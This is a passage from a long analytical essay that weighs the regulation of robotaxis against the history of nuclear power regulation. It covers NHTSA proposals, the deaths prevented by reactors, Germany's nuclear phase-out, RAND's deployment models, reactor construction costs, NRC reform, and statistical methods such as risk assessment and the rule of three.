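- power for NHTSA to make every operator test for a dangerous behaviour that one of them has shown, and prove by a deadline that it has been fixed
- reports of near misses, sensor failures and remote takeovers as well as crashes
- independent public analysis of the most important incidents

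The directives would describe what a car must not do and leave each company to decide how to change its software. NHTSA would need more people to do this, but it lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

Bauranov's evidence of repetition is suggestive, but he gives no rates, so it is hard to tell whether these events are becoming rarer per mile. An important difference between the barrier crash and Davis-Besse is that Waymo had the warning. Everyone in the industry had heard about the Cruise crash, and Exponent's findings were public by January 2024, but nobody required Waymo to show that its own cars would behave differently. This supports Bauranov's directives more than his reporting system.

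A bigger difficulty is that Waymo provides more than 95 percent of American robotaxi rides. Its failures with school buses and closed freeways mostly repeated its own earlier mistakes, which NHTSA could already address through recalls. Shared lessons will matter more if Tesla, Zoox and others grow. Robotaxi companies may also be less willing to share than the utilities that founded INPO. Those utilities mostly had local monopolies and lost nothing by helping one another, whereas Waymo gained when Cruise closed.

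Bauranov's history counts against the argument that the AEC failed because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave one department both jobs for aviation, and the fatal accident rate in the 1930s fell to about a tenth of its 1920s level. The FAA had a duty to promote aviation until 1996. Better aircraft and navigation explain part of the improvement, but aircraft makers had also asked for federal rules because frightened people would not buy tickets. Promoting an industry gives a regulator reason to make it safer when customers can see the accidents and choose to stay away, but electricity customers mostly could not choose which power station supplied them.

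### Entrenchment and the profit motive

*Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), by the law professors Smith and Wansley, argues that governments should act now because they may soon lose the chance. Most American households own a car and resist new rules for drivers, but only a few companies run robotaxis, and they can handle complicated rules. Once millions of people depend on the service, new rules will be much harder to pass. Cities learned this from Uber, which expanded before they could enforce their existing taxi rules or write new ones. The AEC faced a similar problem in 1971. About a hundred reactors were already on order when it had to decide how strict to be about emergency cooling.

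But early regulators know little about what will go wrong. In 1980 the social scientist David Collingridge described this dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people understand it least. Smith and Wansley find the disagreement over when to regulate in one sentence of a 2022 United Nations resolution, which says that countries introducing new road technology should take account of the scientific evidence. European delegates accepted the sentence because they thought it meant that regulation should come before experience on the road, and the American delegates accepted it because they thought it meant that experience should come first.

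Most of Smith and Wansley's proposals concern the power of a future robotaxi monopoly and its effects on cities. They want charges or limits that reflect congestion, pollution and wear on roads, and protection for people whom the cars' cameras record. To keep the market open, they would ban contracts that lock customers in and would let riders compare services in one place. Fares would have to be transparent and the same for every rider on the same trip, and each company would need enough cars for an emergency. They still expect that robotaxis could improve safety and access for people who cannot drive.

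Raschke worries that competition could lead companies to make their cars drive more aggressively. He imagines managers arguing that passengers want to arrive sooner, or that a rival has already made its cars more aggressive. On a visit to San Francisco he saw a Waymo car turn into an occupied crosswalk and pass within a foot or two of the people in it. One such incident proves little about the fleet, but in 2025, after his visit, a Waymo manager told the Wall Street Journal that the company was making its cars "confidently assertive". Waymo's reason was that hesitant cars disrupt traffic, which is true, and the change may have made some trips safer. Outsiders can't easily check, because Waymo does not publish the settings.

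Raschke favours more openness and some form of public ownership or operation, though he accepts that political pressure can be as dangerous as profit. The Soviet nuclear industry supports that caution. It was a state monopoly with no shareholders, but it failed to pass on a warning, just as Babcock & Wilcox had. By 1983, its designers knew that inserting the control rods in reactors like Chernobyl's could briefly increase the power. They had not corrected the rods by April 1986, and the operators on duty did not know of the danger.

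### Frozen designs, lawsuits and recalls

Opponents of early regulation reply that a rule can outlive the reason for it. From 1940 to 1983, American rules required cars to use standard sealed headlamps, which kept better European lamps off the roads for years. A New Jersey bill could similarly lock in a type of sensor for driverless cars. Popa (2026), in *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar*, reports that it would require lidar as well as cameras, which would exclude Tesla's camera-only robotaxis. Lidar may well make a car safer today, but a legislature that requires it is betting that no company will match it with cameras or some future sensor.

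This is a good argument against rules that specify equipment, but a much weaker one against rules that specify results. A law could require a car to stop for a school bus without mentioning how it must detect one. Morrison and Bauranov both favour rules of this kind. But engineers can tune a product to pass a known test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. Approval also has to be repeated when the software changes. Waymo's school-bus problem began with a software change, so a car that had passed a test in the summer of 2025 could have failed it that autumn.

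The opponents also reply that the law already makes carelessness expensive. No equivalent of Price-Anderson limits what a robotaxi company can owe, and a company that does all the driving can't blame its customer. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, even though jurors found the driver mostly responsible. Recalls also bring bad publicity and sometimes cause robotaxi companies to lose profitable routes. Lawsuits and recalls both depend on what happened on the road, so officials don't have to predict which design will be dangerous.

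Liability works less well when a company settles privately, as Uber did with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. The only person convicted was the employee behind the wheel, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Lawsuits and recalls also come after the harm, and a start-up with little money may have nothing left to lose.

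Some harm never reaches a court. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine for two minutes may make a fire worse, but nobody can show by how much. In July 2026, Morrison called on the companies to keep their cars out of the way of emergency crews. Later that month, a California congressman introduced a bill to set national standards for preventing this, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

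## The view that fear and heavy regulation were the real failure

Too much caution can also cause harm that never reaches a court. When a utility cancels a reactor and burns coal instead, the smoke shortens lives across several states, but no doctor can say which deaths the reactor would have prevented. In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer describe an "invisible graveyard" of people who die because a society hesitates to adopt a safer technology.

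This reading of nuclear history is right only if reactors were safer than what people used instead, and if fear and regulation stopped reactors that high costs or unfinished engineering would not have stopped anyway. The evidence for the first claim is very strong, but the evidence for the second is mixed.

### Deaths that reactors prevented

*Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimates how many people would have died if fossil fuels had supplied the electricity that reactors generated between 1971 and 2009. The estimate starts from average death rates per terawatt-hour, the amount of electricity a 1,000-megawatt reactor produces in six or seven weeks.

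| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 28.67 |
| Natural gas | 2.82 |
| Nuclear | 0.074 |

The death rates come from European research and cover accidents and air pollution at every stage from mining to waste disposal. Kharecha and Hansen assumed that coal would have replaced about 95 percent of the nuclear output and gas the rest. On that assumption, each terawatt-hour from a reactor prevented 0.95 × 28.67 + 0.05 × 2.82 − 0.074 deaths, or about 27. Reactors generated roughly 66,000 terawatt-hours in that period, so they prevented about 1.8 million deaths. Kharecha and Hansen calculated the total country by country and got 1.84 million.

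The death rates for fossil fuels could be about four times too high or too low, so the true total could be anywhere from under half a million to over seven million. The assumption that coal would have replaced the reactors matters even more. If gas had replaced them all, the same arithmetic would give about 180,000 deaths. Coal is the more realistic assumption for most of the period, because coal plants resemble reactors in size and running hours and American law restricted gas in new power stations from 1978 to 1987.

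Kharecha and Hansen attribute 4,900 deaths to nuclear power itself, most of them apparently predicted cancer deaths from radioactive fallout. They suspect this is too many, since a United Nations committee could firmly attribute only 43 deaths to radiation from Chernobyl by 2006. A 2006 report for Green members of the European Parliament predicted far more, with 30,000 to 60,000 eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl. But even 60,000 deaths would add only about one death per terawatt-hour, which would leave nuclear power safer than gas and much safer than coal.

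Other researchers have found the same pattern using different methods. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a 2010 National Research Council study that found that replacing America's 104 reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year.

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) gives a much larger figure. It estimates that the world lost 318 million years of life because countries built fewer reactors after Chernobyl. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, the paper extended the growth in reactors before 1986, found that the world was 389 plants short of that trend, and estimated that each missing plant would have saved more than 800,000 years of life through cleaner air.

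Makarin and colleagues warn against taking the result literally, and the American share of it, 141 million years, looks especially doubtful. By 1973, utilities had already ordered all the American plants that opened in the 1980s. Those orders were running out, so the growth would mostly have ended within a few years even without the Chernobyl accident.

Their political evidence is more convincing, and shows that nuclear power's competitors made use of the public's real fear. After Chernobyl, fossil fuel companies gave more money to American congressional candidates, and members who received it became more likely to vote against nuclear power. British members of parliament sponsored by mining unions also began to speak against it more often.

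### Germany closes its reactors

In 2010 Germany's government decided to let the country's newest reactors run into the 2030s. After the Fukushima accident the following March, it closed eight of the seventeen reactors almost at once and scheduled the rest to close by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023. No change in the German plants or the electricity market caused this decision, so economists can compare the country before and after the decision with some confidence.

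In *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a machine-learning model on data about electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power plant output to predict how much each plant would generate in any given hour. They ran it for the years up to 2017, with and without the nuclear closures.

The closures removed an average of 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced a little over half of it. Imports replaced 10 terawatt-hours and gas 8, and most of the rest came from lignite, a soft brown coal that pollutes heavily. Jarvis and colleagues used each plant's emissions and earlier estimates of the harm such emissions cause to calculate that the closures led to more than 1,100 extra deaths a year.

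They checked this with a separate method that used pollution monitors near power stations and counted only people who lived within 20 kilometres. This put the damage to health at $4.3 billion a year, which implies about 540 deaths, instead of $8.7 billion. They prefer the higher figure because it covers more pollutants and accounts for how far pollution travels.

With higher operating costs and carbon emissions included, the total cost was about $12 billion a year. Jarvis and colleagues lowered this to between €3 billion and €8 billion in the published version, which uses data up to 2019. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the benefits from lower accident risk and less nuclear waste at only $0.2 billion a year. Even so, 81 percent of Germans supported the closures in a 2015 survey. Deschenes's *Out of phase* (2022) suggests that people can picture a nuclear accident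 but cannot connect a death from air pollution to a particular power station.

Other estimates differ mainly because they are based on different alternative scenarios. Kharecha and Sato (2019), in *How Energy Choices After Fukushima Impacted Human Health and the Environment*, estimated that Germany and Japan could have prevented about 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017 by cutting coal instead of nuclear power. The campaign group WePlanet (2026) puts the deaths from the German closures at 24,000, but it assumes that coal replaced 98 percent of the lost output until 2023, far more than Jarvis and colleagues found.

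Mark Delucchi, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the environmental news site Grist that the German study answers too easy a question. He said everyone already knew that coal probably does more harm than nuclear power, and the important question is how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. Jarvis replied that the German debate had been about prices and carbon, with little attention to air pollution.

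A more serious difficulty is that Germany was building wind and solar power very quickly. *Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) compares Germany with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it. After the phase-out began, Germany's emissions from fossil fuels fell more slowly than the comparison group's, but by 2023 the gap had disappeared because Germany's renewables had grown faster. Between March 2023 and March 2024, when the last reactors closed, nuclear power's share of German electricity fell from 5 percent to zero, while coal's share also fell, from 25 to 24 percent, according to The Conversation.

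If the closures caused the extra growth in renewables, much of the harm was temporary. But the reactors could have replaced more coal, even in 2024, if Germany would have built the same wind and solar farms anyway. Jarvis and colleagues tested a middle case in which Germany would have built noticeably fewer renewables without the closures, and Deschenes reports that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The closures probably killed at least several hundred people a year for most of a decade, far more than any accident at a German reactor had killed.

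In Japan, the loss of nuclear power also raised electricity prices, and people used less heating. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that more people then died in very cold weather. They estimate, in a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Shutdown of nuclear after Fukushima caused more deaths than the accident itself*, that these deaths probably outnumbered those from the accident within four years, assuming the results hold for the whole country.

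### Road deaths and the bills of 2017

Frazier and Thierer make the same argument about self-driving cars. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, the years after Congress failed to pass the SELF DRIVE Act and its Senate counterpart. They argue that a national framework would have brought self-driving cars to more places sooner. They accept that this would not have prevented all the deaths, but think it would clearly have saved "many lives". They blame safety groups, unions, trial lawyers and insurers, who warned that the public would become "crash test dummies".

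The R Street Institute doesn't estimate how many lives the bills would have saved, but Waymo's mileage suggests a rough limit. By late October 2026, its cars had driven a little over 300 million miles without a human driver. The recent US road death rate is about 1.26 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been involved in about four deaths over that distance. If the bills had led the fleet to drive ten times as far without killing anyone, they would have prevented about forty deaths. To prevent even 1 percent of the 278,000 deaths, perfectly safe cars would have had to drive about 220 billion miles.

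No law could have produced those miles in 2018, because nobody had a car ready to drive them. The lack of a law also did little to hold Waymo back. Its cars had steering wheels and pedals and met the ordinary vehicle standards, so they needed no federal approval. General Motors' experience supports Frazier and Thierer's argument better. GM asked NHTSA to exempt one car without manual controls in 2018 and another in 2022, and never received a decision on either. When it shelved the second car in 2024, it cited regulatory uncertainty.

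The argument is stronger now than it was in 2017. Frazier and Thierer write that there was already "clear evidence" in 2017 that self-driving cars were safer than the average driver in many settings, but the cars had driven far too few miles without a human at the wheel to show this. Waymo now has a much longer driverless record. If its cars are as safe as they appear, a city that keeps them out accepts deaths it could prevent.

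Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, blames psychology more than Congress in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026). He begins with a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that turned off traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops, but some also asked remote staff for confirmation, and the requests came faster than the staff could answer. Cars stopped in the intersections with their hazard lights flashing. Local news covered the event, though nobody was hurt, but not the 115 or so Americans who die in road crashes on an average day.

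Slotkin argues that nearly all drivers believe they are better than average, so they compare a self-driving car with the careful driver they imagine themselves to be instead of the tired or drunk driver it might replace. Better crash data therefore does little to make people feel safe, even though Waymo reports 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers on the same roads. He says hospitals spent thirty years learning that making people safe and making them feel safe are different problems, and that robotaxi companies will have to learn this too.

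He is right that the coverage was out of proportion to the harm, but the power cut also gave the city a good reason to worry. Unlike human drivers, a whole fleet can stop at once because a remote office is busy. If the stopped cars block streets during an emergency, they could delay an ambulance even if none of them crashes. It is reasonable to ask more of a company whose cars can all fail together than of one average driver.

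### RAND's model of waiting for perfection

The best-known estimate of how many deaths caution could cause on the roads comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. They compared allowing self-driving cars once they are slightly safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios.

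| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10 percent safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90 percent safer by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Self-driving cars cover 80 percent of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early introduction saved more lives in the near term in most of the 500 scenarios, and in the long term in all of them. Kalra and Groves stress that time matters most, because the cars improve by driving and so become safer sooner the earlier they are on the road.

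About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars that were 10 percent safer had covered 1 percent of all miles, they would have saved about 37 lives that year. If cars that were 90 percent safer had covered 80 percent of miles, they would have saved about 27,000. Almost all the benefit of deploying early therefore comes from reaching widespread use sooner, rather than from the first imperfect cars.

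The result depends on the user's assumptions about how fast people will adopt the cars and how fast the cars will improve. As RAND explains, the model calculates deaths from those assumptions and does not predict either rate. A critic could reasonably assume that developers would learn nearly as much from simulations and a small fleet, in which case waiting would cause fewer extra deaths. The scenarios also leave out the possibility that early crashes put people off. Kalra herself warned that a backlash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. She thought the right time to deploy the cars was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

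RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was then president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, and had worked on Google's programme. It says that neither he nor the companies influenced the report.

Events since then have resembled neither scenario. Nobody could buy a self-driving car in 2020, and nobody can in December 2026, mainly because no company has built one that works almost anywhere. Waymo started small, in places it knew well, and then expanded. Neither policy in the model allows for this approach, which lets a company learn from real roads without exposing many people to an unproven car.

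### Did regulation make reactors expensive?

Frazier and Thierer link self-driving cars to nuclear reactors by citing the writer J. Storrs Hall, who argues that overregulation "clobbered the learning curve" of nuclear power. In his view, reactors would have become cheap if governments had let companies keep building them.

AI Impacts tries to estimate what the United States gave up. If reactors replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, they would prevent about 20,000 deaths annually. If they replaced gas, they would prevent about 2,000. The lower figure fits the present better, because coal's share of American electricity fell from 45 percent in 2010 to 20 percent in 2022.

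AI Impacts also estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power would save $16 billion a year, but this figure depends on why reactors became expensive. New American reactors produce electricity at about $150 per megawatt-hour, and construction accounts for roughly 80 percent of that. South Korea has built reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. At Korean construction costs, the price would fall to about $60 per megawatt-hour, which is less than coal. AI Impacts treats this as the price under "a different regulatory regime", which assumes that regulation explains the whole difference in construction costs between the two countries.

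Of the four main studies of reactor costs, only *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) tries to measure how much of the increase came from safety rules. *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (Koomey and Hultman, 2007) covers the United States, and *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) covers France. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares countries.

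| Study | Coverage | Trend in costs | Share of the rise it can attribute to regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey and Hultman | 99 US reactors | Up, both before and after Three Mile Island | None; it does not separate causes |
| Grubler | The French programme | Up, roughly threefold | None; he emphasises changes of design |
| Lovering and colleagues | 349 reactors in seven countries | Steeply up in the United States, down in South Korea | None; it compares countries |
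| Eash-Gates and colleagues | US plants, 1976–2017 | Up, even for repeated designs | About 30 percent, for one building |

Koomey and Hultman mainly wanted to check cost forecasts. They calculated the cost of each reactor's electricity, including construction, fuel and operation, and argued that anyone who predicts a cost far below the historical median should have to justify it. Costs were already rising before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the rules that followed it cannot explain the whole increase. Earlier rules might explain part of it, since regulators were adding requirements throughout the 1970s.

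France is a useful test because it avoided many of the conditions that Americans blame. One state-owned utility built a few standard designs in long series, and opponents had little power to delay it, but costs still rose. Grubler's estimate was probably too high, because the utility had not published its actual spending. France's public audit court published those figures in 2012, and they show a rise from about €1,070 per kilowatt at the first plant of the main programme to between roughly €1,400 and €2,100 at the last ones. American costs rose several times as fast. The French record suggests that reactors tend to become more expensive even in favourable conditions, and that something in the United States made the problem much worse.

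South Korea is the optimists' best example. Lovering and colleagues, who worked for a pro-nuclear think tank, found that costs there fell as the country built more reactors. They measured "overnight" cost, which leaves out interest, as if the plant were built in a night. In a published reply, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected that overnight cost hides the expense of long delays, and that the Korean figures came from the industry and had not been independently audited.

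Even if the figures are right, they do not show that lighter regulation produced the savings. South Korea based its reactors on American designs and much of its regulation on American rules. It also had lower wages, one main customer and steady orders, which let the same crews move from plant to plant. Some of the savings may also have come from weak oversight. In 2012 and 2013, investigators found that suppliers had faked safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts.

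### Where the money went

Eash-Gates and colleagues started with the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative capacity doubles. Forecasters usually assume a rate between 1 and 10 percent for reactors. Across 107 American plants, the rate was −115 percent, meaning that the cost per kilowatt rose by a factor of 2.15 with each doubling.

That average could have hidden progress on individual designs, so they looked separately at the four standard designs that American utilities had built most often. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

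They then divided the increase between 1976 and 1987 among 61 categories of spending on one standard type of plant. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the rise. A government cost database from 1988 lists several reasons, including new safety rules, designs that kept changing to meet them, rebuilding finished work, and low worker morale. Many of these begin with regulation, but the database does not show how much each contributed.

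They also modeled the containment building in detail. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and about 30 percent of the increase came from what they call safety-related interference, in which inspections and quality checks slow construction. Other causes included poor site management and deliberate design changes. For example, Westinghouse's newest reactor needs less emergency cooling equipment because air can flow between its steel shell and its concrete outer wall, but the steel must then stand by itself and is five times as thick as before.

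The 30 percent is probably a minimum for that building, since safety was one reason for the new design and may have contributed to the poor productivity. But the figure can't simply be applied to a whole reactor, because the building makes up only 3 or 4 percent of a plant's cost, and Eash-Gates and colleagues had to judge which changes to count as safety.

Low productivity explains much of the rest. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel that workers installed per hour fell by 40 percent, and the amount of concrete by half. Productivity fell across American construction over the study period, but five or six times as fast in nuclear work. The steepest drop came between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island, which suggests that regulation played a part. But in one survey, workers were idle or held up for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, and missing tools and materials caused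 more than a quarter of this lost time, a problem that utilities could have fixed without NRC approval.

The ongoing cost of regulation is easier to estimate. Makarin and colleagues cite a think tank's figure of about $60 million a year for the average American plant, around half of it for legal liabilities. For a large reactor, that is about $7.50 per megawatt-hour, far too little to explain a price of $150. If regulation is the main cause of the high price, it must raise it mostly by making plants more expensive to build.

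Regulation was very probably one of the largest causes of the American cost increase, but none of these studies shows that it was the main one. A rule that raises costs is also not necessarily bad. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that burned through the cables of several safety systems. The NRC later required owners to separate or protect such cables. The work was expensive in existing plants, but it corrected a dangerous flaw. The most wasteful rules were probably those that changed during construction, because builders had to tear out work that had been acceptable when they did it.

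### Vogtle

The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia should have avoided that problem. Under the old system, a utility got permission to build first and permission to operate years later. Congress and the NRC had replaced this with a single licence for both. The NRC approved the design in 2011 and issued the licence in February 2012.

Vogtle's owners expected to spend about $14 billion and finish the reactors in 2016 and 2017. They spent about $35 billion, including financing, and the reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late. Westinghouse began construction before finishing the detailed design, and a factory in Louisiana delivered large prefabricated sections late and with defects. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, workers at Vogtle and at a sister project in South Carolina installed concrete at a rate eight to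 thirteen times slower than the rate in the industry's planning guidelines. The South Carolina utilities abandoned their project in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

Regulation did add to the cost. In 2009 the NRC required new designs to withstand the impact of a large aircraft, and Westinghouse had to redesign the outer building. Inspectors also made the builders redo work that did not match the licensed plans. But most of the delay came after the rules had settled, when companies tried to build four reactors at once with a supply chain that had not built one for decades. People who blame overregulation can answer that it had destroyed that supply chain. This is only partly convincing, because weak demand and high interest rates also drove the cancellations of reactor orders in the 1970s.

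### Reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Both parties in Congress have accepted much of the case against the NRC. The Senate passed the ADVANCE Act 88 to 2 in June 2024. The act reduces licensing fees for developers of new kinds of reactors and sets a 25-month deadline for decisions on some new reactors at existing sites. It also made the NRC rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power or its benefits to society.

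President Trump went much further in four executive orders in May 2025. In one, he told the NRC to decide on each new reactor application within 18 months, to weigh the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety, and to finish overhauling its rules by November 2026. He also asked the agency to reconsider its long-standing assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. In June 2025 he dismissed one of the NRC's five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a specific reason.

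Another order created an Energy Department pilot programme for experimental reactors outside its national laboratories, which aimed to start at least three by 4 July 2026. The department approves these reactors itself, so they do not need a licence from the NRC. In January 2026 the broadcaster NPR reported that the department had rewritten its safety rules for the programme without telling the public, cutting more than 750 pages. In March 2026 the NRC gave TerraPower, a company that Bill Gates founded, a permit to build a reactor in Wyoming, less than two years after it applied.

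Critics think these changes bring back the conflict of interest that led Congress to split the AEC. The Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's promotional work, now both chooses which experimental reactors to support and approves them, with a public deadline to meet, much as Strauss did with the Fermi reactor. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists had already objected to the ADVANCE Act, arguing that the new mission it gave the NRC would push the agency towards the bare minimum of regulation.

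Supporters can reply that the old arrangement was also biased. The NRC took the blame if a reactor melted down but not if a utility burned coal instead, so it had good reason to ask for another study. The Kemeny commission, which was not friendly to the industry, also warned that large numbers of rules can distract people from real dangers. A regulator could drop many of those rules and still be independent of the industry and the White House. Lower fees and firm deadlines do not require dismissing commissioners or keeping safety rules from the public.

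Faster licensing may also save less time than its supporters hope. Vogtle's owners applied for their licence in March 2008 and waited almost four years for it, partly because Westinghouse was still changing the design. They then took more than eleven years to bring the first reactor into service.

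## How safety can be shown when serious accidents are rare

Much of the argument over caution exists because regulators can't know in advance how often a reactor will melt down or a robotaxi will kill someone. Serious accidents are so rare that even a dangerous machine can run for years without one. Engineers can calculate the risk from the failure rates of the machine's parts. They can do this before any accident happens, but it works only if they have thought of every important way the machine could fail. They can also count accidents and divide by the years or miles of operation. Counting includes failures nobody thought of, but only after people have been hurt. The nuclear industry has relied heavily on calculation, while robotaxi companies make their public case for safety mostly by counting.

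### Calculating a reactor's risk from its parts

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident from the chances of the failures that could lead to it. Engineers start with the accident and work backwards, drawing a diagram called a fault tree that shows what would have to go wrong at each step. They multiply the chances when several things must all fail, and add them when any one failure would be enough. Adding is accurate when the chances are small.

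Suppose a reactor's fuel melts if the grid fails, both backup generators fail, and the staff cannot restore power in time. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Failure | Chance |
|---|---|
| The grid fails | 0.05 per year |
| Generator A does not start | 0.02 |
| Generator B does not start | 0.02 |
| Staff do not restore power in time | 0.2 |

Multiplying them gives 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.000004, or one meltdown in 250,000 years. But this assumes that the generators fail independently. If there is also a 0.001 chance that they fail together, perhaps because of a bad batch of fuel, the chance that both fail rises from 0.0004 to 0.0014. The plant would then melt down about once in 71,000 years.

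Now suppose that once in a thousand years a flood cuts off the grid, disables both generators and prevents repairs. The yearly chance of a meltdown would rise from 0.000014 to about 0.001, or once in a thousand years. An analyst who left out the flood would underestimate the risk about seventyfold, even with perfect data on the generators.

A missing scenario always makes the total too low. As Bunn puts it, "We can only assess what we imagine". He considers the method essential for finding a plant's weak points, but less reliable for estimating how dangerous the plant is overall. In this example, the owner could see from the tree that a third generator in the same basement would be nearly useless, even if the estimate of one flood in a thousand years were badly wrong.

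### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the danger from American reactors. His team analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The NRC published the result, the Reactor Safety Study, in October 1975.

Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor would melt down about once in 20,000 reactor-years, and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. With a hundred reactors running, an accident that killed a thousand people would happen about once in a million years. The study's summary compared this with the chance of a meteorite killing as many.

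Critics attacked the team's confidence as much as its estimates. The summary said the true probabilities were probably within a factor of five of its estimates. In 1978 a review group appointed by the NRC and led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the team had "greatly understated" its margins of error. There was little data on rare failures, and the team had to rely on judgement about how operators would behave and how often one cause would disable several systems. Lewis's group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The comparison with meteorites also counted only deaths soon after an accident, not later deaths from cancer.

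In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. It supported one finding by Rasmussen's team, that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on. But according to Bunn, no risk assessment had ever included the exact sequences of events at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and analysts had dismissed the sequence at Fukushima as too unlikely to worry about.

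### Four releases in 18,000 reactor-years

By 2019, the world's power reactors had run for about 18,000 reactor-years. Bunn counts four major releases of radioactive material in that time, presumably from Chernobyl and the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima. That is one release per 4,500 reactor-years, about 220 times the NRC's goal of less than one per million.

This figure depends on what counts as an event. One tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so they are weaker evidence about the risk than three separate accidents would be. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that no Western regulator would have licensed. The table shows the result for each way of counting, with the range of rates consistent with that count at 95 percent confidence.

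| What is counted | Events | Rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the NRC's goal | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reactor | 4 | 1 in 4,500 | 220 | 60 to 570 |
| Each accident | 2 | 1 in 9,000 | 110 | 13 to 400 |
| Fukushima only | 1 | 1 in 18,000 | 56 | 1.4 to 310 |

The last row leaves the few hundred reactor-years of Chernobyl-type plants in the total, which makes little difference.

An American regulator can reasonably exclude Chernobyl, but excluding Fukushima is much harder to justify, because General Electric designed the reactors there and American utilities still run others much like them. Owners have since bought portable pumps and improved their flood defences, but people can point to similar fixes after every accident, and if they exclude each accident once its cause is fixed, the count will always be zero. Bunn's comparison is therefore rough but fair, and the goal looks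 too optimistic for the reactors that were actually running.

Rasmussen's estimate fits the record better. At one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the world should have had about one by 2019. It actually had three accidents, which melted the fuel in five large reactors. If his estimate applied worldwide, three or more accidents would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time, so it was probably too low, but not absurdly so.

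Neither figure covers everything people lost. Bunn points out that regulators mostly judge nuclear accidents by their effects on health, but the main harms from Fukushima were the evacuation of more than 150,000 people and costs of well over $100 billion.

### The rule of three

A machine that has never had a serious accident might be very safe, or it might not have run long enough to have one. The rule of three gives the highest accident rate that is still plausible after a clean record.

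Suppose a fleet of cars causes deaths at a true rate of r per mile. If the deaths are independent, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. This chance equals 5 percent when rn is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be less than 5 percent. So after n miles without a death, one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than 3/n.

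*Driving to Safety* (2016), an earlier RAND study by Kalra and Susan Paddock, applied this to self-driving cars. The United States then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them n miles without a death, where 3/n = 1.09/100,000,000, so n is about 275 million. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

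The calculation changes if somebody dies. After one death, the highest plausible rate is 4.74/n instead of 3/n.

| Deaths so far | Highest plausible rate in n miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 711 million |

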